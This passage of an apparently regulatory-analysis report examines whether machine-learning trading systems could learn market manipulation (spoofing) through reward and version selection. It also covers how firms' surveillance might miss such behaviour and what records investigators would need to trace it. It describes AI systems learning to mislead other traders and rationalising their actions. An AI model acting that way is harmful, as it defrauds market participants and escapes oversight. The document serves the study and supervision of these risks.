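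### What firms' own surveillance would catch

A firm is better placed than a regulator to discover that its system has learned to spoof, because it has both the orders and the code. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025) reported on ten firms that trade with their own money. The FCA examined each firm's latest assessment of its compliance with RTS 6 and the supporting documents, requested further data and met the firms.

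Many firms had built their own systems for detecting market abuse and tailored them to their type of trading. Some monitored several asset classes and venues together, which would help them detect a strategy that posts false orders on one exchange and trades on another. Most had clear rules for escalating alerts, and some rechecked a random sample of the alerts they had closed.

Other firms had not invested enough for their surveillance to keep up with their trading. Some lacked formal procedures for investigating alerts, so alerts often stayed open for longer. In some cases a few staff had to deal with many alerts.

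This matters more for a learning system than for a person, because questioning the people involved may not reveal that anything is wrong. An analyst who receives an alert about a market-making system might ask its developers whether they designed it to post false orders. They would truthfully say no, and the analyst, with many more alerts waiting, might close the case. To find learned spoofing, the analyst would have to examine what the system repeatedly does. Some firms' compliance staff lacked the technical knowledge to question trading behaviour effectively.

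The FCA also found that some firms mainly tested whether their algorithms worked properly and considered misconduct more thoroughly in surveillance after trading. A learned pattern of misconduct could therefore reach a live market before anyone looked for it. Some firms tested their algorithms on historical periods of market stress. These tests can reveal a program that malfunctions in a crisis, but no historical replay can show whether spoofing would be profitable.

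Firms also introduced algorithms slowly, starting with small pilot trades that they examined closely. This is a sensible precaution against faulty code, but a spoofing strategy needs orders large enough to influence other traders, so it might not appear until the firm raised the size limits. If the system kept learning after its launch, it might not have developed the strategy until after the pilot.

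Most of the firms clearly defined a material change, meaning a change to an algorithm that requires a new review. It is unclear from the published findings whether retraining counts as one. If it doesn't, a system could learn a new way of trading without new approval. Firms that bought algorithms relied on the suppliers' simulation tests, and some did not understand well how the algorithms had been developed.

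The FCA published no figures on how many alerts these firms received or how many concerned spoofing, and its findings don't mention machine learning. It gave every firm individual feedback. According to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request that September, it used attestations, or formal assurances, with two of the firms to make sure they improved. It had made no further data requests since completing the review.

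## Whether anyone could tell a learned strategy from a programmed one

A regulator that finds spoofing in a firm's orders still has to work out where the pattern came from before anyone can count it as learned. Order data alone won't settle this, and the evidence that could is inside the firm, if the firm kept it.

### What order records leave out

Order records are detailed, but they don't include the reason for an order. RTS 6, formally the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), requires high-frequency firms to record the price, size and exact time of every order, along with each later amendment, cancellation or trade. They must also record which person or algorithm made the investment decision, and whether the order belongs to a market-making strategy. The market-making field comes closest to giving a reason, but a firm whose market maker had learned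 to spoof would still honestly enter "true".

Suppose three firms each post the 20,000-share false bid from the earlier worked example, sell 1,000 shares at the higher price and cancel the bid. At the first firm, a trader does this by hand. At the second, a programmer wrote the sequence into a system, and at the third, a system learned it in training. The records would contain the trader's personal identification code, so a regulator could tell that a person had placed those orders. For the other two firms, the records would contain an identification code for the algorithm, which doesn't show whether the strategy was programmed or learned.

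The timing of spoofing offers some clues to its origin. If it begins on the day a firm releases new software, a programmer may have written it. If it develops over several weeks while the code stays the same, the system more likely learned it through training. The AFM notes that a self-learning algorithm's behaviour can drift in this way because of new data, changed market conditions or feedback from the market. But a system that learned to spoof in a simulator could do it from its first day on an exchange, and a programmer could introduce a scheme gradually to avoid notice.

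Asking the system doesn't help much either. A network trained by reinforcement learning outputs orders without reasons. A trading agent built on a language model could write an explanation, but the AFM warns that such models sometimes rationalise questionable actions. It advises against treating their output as evidence unless the output is traceable to source data and a person has reviewed it.

### Where people's choices enter

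People make many decisions before a system learns anything, and they can make each one with or without manipulation in mind:

| Decision | Without wanting manipulation | In order to get manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function | Reward trading profit | Add a bonus when prices rise after the system's bids |
| Action set | Allow orders on both sides for market making | Let an execution algorithm post large orders on the side it doesn't need |
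| Training data | Use all the firm's past trades | Use the trades of an employee who spoofs |
| Simulator | Fit the simulated traders to exchange data | Make them easier to fool than real traders |
| Choice of version | Keep the most profitable one | Keep the one that spoofs |
| Retraining | Update the system every week | Remove a penalty that had stopped the spoofing |

The choices in either column could produce the same final model. Someone who wanted to spoof without leaving incriminating code could make the choices on the right and let training produce the spoofing. That would not be learned manipulation, even though it came from training, because a person wanted it. An investigator therefore has to establish both how the pattern arose and what the people involved knew.

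### Keeping the most profitable version

A firm's choice of which trained version to use is the hardest decision to classify. A reinforcement learning system typically starts from random settings and tries random actions, so two training runs with the same design can produce different strategies. A firm therefore has good reason to train many versions, test them all and keep the one that earns the most.

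Suppose that each run has a 2% chance of producing a version that spoofs, and that such versions always earn more than honest ones. A firm that trains a single version has a 2% chance of deploying a spoofer. If it trains 100 versions and keeps the most profitable, the chance is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

Nobody asked for spoofing, and each training run is no more likely to produce it than before. If a version that doesn't spoof earned the most in half of the cases where a spoofing version existed, the chance of the firm selecting a spoofing version would still be about 43%. This assumes the firm tests its versions in a market that reacts to their orders, since tests on historical replay would eliminate the spoofing versions.

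Trading firms rarely describe how they choose between versions of a strategy. The nearest evidence is about the smaller decision of which inputs to give a price-prediction model. The AFM explains that a firm doesn't need to understand why an input has predictive value before adding it. This is reasonable for a forecast, because the input can't affect the market by itself. If staff choose whole trading strategies the same way, they may never ask whether the best one makes its money by misleading other traders.

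It is unclear whether a strategy that staff pick in this way is learned or chosen. Mizuta's genetic algorithm made much the same kind of selection automatically, and people readily call such selection learning when software does it. It looks more like a decision when a manager compares 100 versions and deploys the best.

The manager chose the version, but training produced the false orders. If the manager saw only a table of profits, the manipulation was learned, because nobody chose or wanted the pattern. It would not count as learned if the manager had read the order logs and recognised the spoofing before choosing it. A manager who noticed a strange cancellation rate and decided not to look into it would be a borderline case, since they might not have wanted to spoof but may well have been reckless.

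When a firm selects among its trading programs by performance, it can also preserve manipulation that nobody planned and no program learned. For example, a typing error could make a conventional market maker's bids 20 times too large. If the program then sold at better prices than the firm's other programs and canceled the oversized bids after each sale, the firm would keep it. From outside, this would look the same as learned manipulation, even though the program was never trained.

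### What an investigator would need

To find out where a pattern came from, an investigator would want:

- **Every version of the model, with dates.** The investigator could show each version the same recorded order books and see which versions would post the false bid. Historical data are good enough for this, because the test only concerns what the model would send, and other traders' reactions don't matter.
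- **The versions the firm rejected.** If staff passed over a more profitable honest version to deploy one that spoofed, they probably wanted the spoofing.
- **The history of the reward function and action set.** This would reveal, for example, that someone had removed a penalty for suspicious cancellations a week before the pattern appeared.
- **Training logs.** A gradual increase in false bids as they earned more reward would suggest learning. A system that spoofed from the start of training may have had help from a hand-written rule.
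- **The training data and simulator.** The data might contain a human spoofer's trades, and the investigator needs both to repeat the training.
- **The surrounding code.** A conventional rule might set the size of the bid or decide when to cancel it, even if a trained model does everything else.
- **Staff messages and test reports.** These show who knew about the pattern, and when. A lack of messages is weaker evidence, since people can also talk in person.

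Much of this evidence may be hard to get. Azzutti argues that investigations may suffer because firms and their suppliers know far more about their AI systems than the authorities do. The systems also combine a lot of different software and hardware, which makes it difficult to say who contributed what. The AFM says a firm may be unable to reconstruct its own system's decisions if an outside supplier doesn't provide logs, earlier versions or source data.

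### One rerun, step by step

The most informative test would be to repeat the training with one thing changed. In the earlier example, the system's false bid adds an average of $22 to each sale (a $30 gain less $8 for the occasional fill). Suppose the firm trained that system in a simulator and kept everything needed to run the training again.

The investigator repeats the original training 20 times with different random starting points, then 20 more times with a reward that values each sale at the best price available just before the system posted its large bid. The simulated traders still react to the bid, but the reward no longer includes the $30. Since the bid now loses $8 on average, a system that learns from reward should stop posting it.

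| Original reward | Changed reward | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Usually spoofs | Stops spoofing | The system learned to spoof because misleading other traders paid |
| Usually spoofs | Still spoofs | A hand-written rule, another reward or copied trades produced the pattern |
| Rarely or never spoofs | Rarely or never spoofs | The live version was a rare result, the records are incomplete, or someone altered the system later |

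The investigator would learn less about the pattern's origin by changing the action set, because a system that can't bid while it is selling can't spoof, whether it learned the tactic or a programmer wrote it. But comparing profits with and without the bids would show how much the firm gained from them, and so how strong a motive its staff had to leave the system alone.

Repeating the training several times without producing a spoofer would not show that the training process cannot produce one. If each run has a 2% chance of producing a spoofer, there is a 67% chance that 20 runs produce none. The investigator would need about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the firm originally kept the best of 100 versions, the investigator also has to repeat that selection, because it may have made a rare result likely.

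Even the clearest result, in the first row, is not evidence of what staff wanted. They might have run the same test, seen the spoofing and used the system anyway. The rerun would establish that the pattern came from training, but the investigator would also need the messages and test reports to establish that nobody had chosen it.

If a system learned on a live exchange, nobody can repeat its training exactly, because the other traders no longer behave as they did. The investigator would have to use a simulator, and the results would depend on how realistically the simulated market reacts to false orders. Saved versions of the model would be especially valuable. For example, if the version from 3 March would post the false bid in 1% of recorded situations and the version from 10 March in 40%, the investigator would know which week's training and messages to examine.

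### What firms have to keep

European rules require much better records of a system's orders than of its training. Under RTS 6, high-frequency firms must keep their order records for five years, and every firm's surveillance system must be able to replay past orders. Five years is only just long enough for some cases, such as the SEC's action against Athena, which came nearly five years after the trading.

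Firms must also record any material change to their trading software, including when it was made, what kind of change it was, who made it and who approved it. This suits code that people write, but if a system retrains itself every night, the person named in the record may only have set up the schedule. A firm might also treat the model's new weights as data rather than software, and not record the change.

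ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) deals with part of this problem. It defines a material change as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance, and recommends that firms consider retesting after they retrain or modify a machine-learning component. It warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. But the briefing is not binding, and it notes that RTS 6 does not specifically address AI. The EU's AI Act doesn't fill this gap, because it does not currently class algorithmic trading as a high-risk use.

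The minimum records that the AFM proposed in its April 2026 study come closest to what an investigator would need.

| Evidence | RTS 6 (binding) | ESMA's briefing (not binding) | AFM's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders and cancellations | Yes, for five years at high-frequency firms | Relies on RTS 6 | Not listed |
| Model versions | Only material software changes | Material changes, which may include retraining | Yes |
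| Changes to the reward function | If material | If material | Yes |
| Training logs | Not listed | Not listed | Retraining history, in unspecified detail |
| Rejected versions | Not listed | Not listed | Unclear |
| Data and simulator for a rerun | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

A firm could therefore meet all three standards and still be unable to repeat the training of its trading system. It might also have deleted the 99 versions it didn't use, which were the best evidence of how it chose the remaining one.

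In April 2026 the AFM also told firms to make their algorithms explainable and auditable and to define a material change consistently. According to its *Expectations for the use of algorithmic trading further clarified* (2026), the AFM planned to ask a number of firms and banks in the third quarter for the validation reports that RTS 6 requires firms to produce every year. Those reports could show whether firms treat retraining as a material change.

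A simpler improvement would be to give every retrained version of an algorithm its own code. Firms already tell regulators which algorithm carried out each transaction, so a regulator could see, before contacting a firm, that a suspicious pattern had started with a particular version. If all versions share a code, a retrained algorithm appears unchanged in the reports. In 2023 the AFM raised the question of when a retrained algorithm becomes a new one.

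### The case for judging only the output

Trading firms have a reasonable objection to this record-keeping. Most of the Dutch firms that the AFM studied in 2022 were not very worried about whether they could explain their models. They argued that regulators should judge any algorithm by its orders, cancellations and trades, however it arrived at them. On this view, machine learning needs no special treatment.

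There are good reasons to judge a trading system by its behavior, however it was developed. Other traders lose the same money to a false bid whether or not a machine learned to post it, and under MAR a regulator can act on the false signals alone. The AFM observes that a model can be too complex for anyone to predict how it will trade, so its output may be the only thing to assess. It also quotes a 2020 paper in which Gary Gensler, who later chaired the SEC, and Lily Bailey suggested that supervisors could focus less on how firms developed a model and more on how it behaves.

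The AFM nevertheless rejects the firms' conclusion. If an algorithm seems to be disrupting the market, someone has to explain its behaviour to determine whether it was legitimate trading. Firms must also make sure beforehand that their algorithms behave as intended, even if they monitor trading afterwards. For a complex model, the AFM thinks this may require extensive testing in an environment realistic enough to include the algorithm's effects on other algorithms. Such testing could reveal learned spoofing before the algorithm reached an exchange.

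A firm also needs to know where a pattern came from to get rid of it. If a programmer wrote the false orders, deleting the rule solves the problem. If the system learned them, blocking one sequence may only lead it to find another, because it is still rewarded for misleading other traders. The firm would have to change the reward or the set of actions available to the system, then check again after each retraining. Other firms with similar systems might need to do the same, but they would have no reason to if the regulator described the case only as spoofing by an algorithm.

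The firms are right that a system's output is enough to detect spoofing and often to punish it, but output alone can't show that the system taught itself to spoof.

### What silence proves

Few people could recognise a learned case, so the fact that none is publicly known is weaker evidence than it first appears that none has occurred. How weak it is depends on how many cases there might be.

Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 30% chance that learned cases exist. Suppose also that surveillance flags 20% of such cases, that investigators trace 20% of the flagged ones to learning, and that 50% of those become public. The chance that any one case becomes public as a learned case is then

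0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 2%.

If there are *n* cases and each has an independent chance of coming to light, the probability of hearing about none of them is 0.98ⁿ. If there are no cases, silence is certain. By Bayes' rule, the chance that learned cases exist, given the silence, is

(0.3 × 0.98ⁿ) / (0.3 × 0.98ⁿ + 0.7).

| Number of cases, if any exist | Chance of silence if they exist | Chance that they exist, after silence |
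|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 29.6% |
| 10 | 82% | 25.9% |
| 50 | 36% | 13.5% |
| 200 | 2% | 0.7% |

The lack of reported cases is therefore much stronger evidence against widespread manipulation than against an isolated case. It gives someone who suspects that a single system has learned to spoof almost no reason to change their mind, but it should nearly convince someone who suspects that 200 have done so that they were wrong.

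All these inputs are invented, and the assumption of independence matters most because the same blind spot could hide every case. Suppose it is equally likely that investigators trace 40% of flagged cases to learning or that they never look into training at all. The average is still 20%, but silence about 50 cases would lower the 30% only to about 19.5%, because investigators who never look into training would report no learning however many cases there were.

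With better records, the absence of public cases would be stronger evidence that none exist. If investigators could trace 80% of flagged cases instead of 20%, each case would have an 8% chance of becoming public. If none did, the chance that 50 cases exist would fall from 30% to about 0.7%, while the chance that a single case exists would fall from 30% only to 28.3%.
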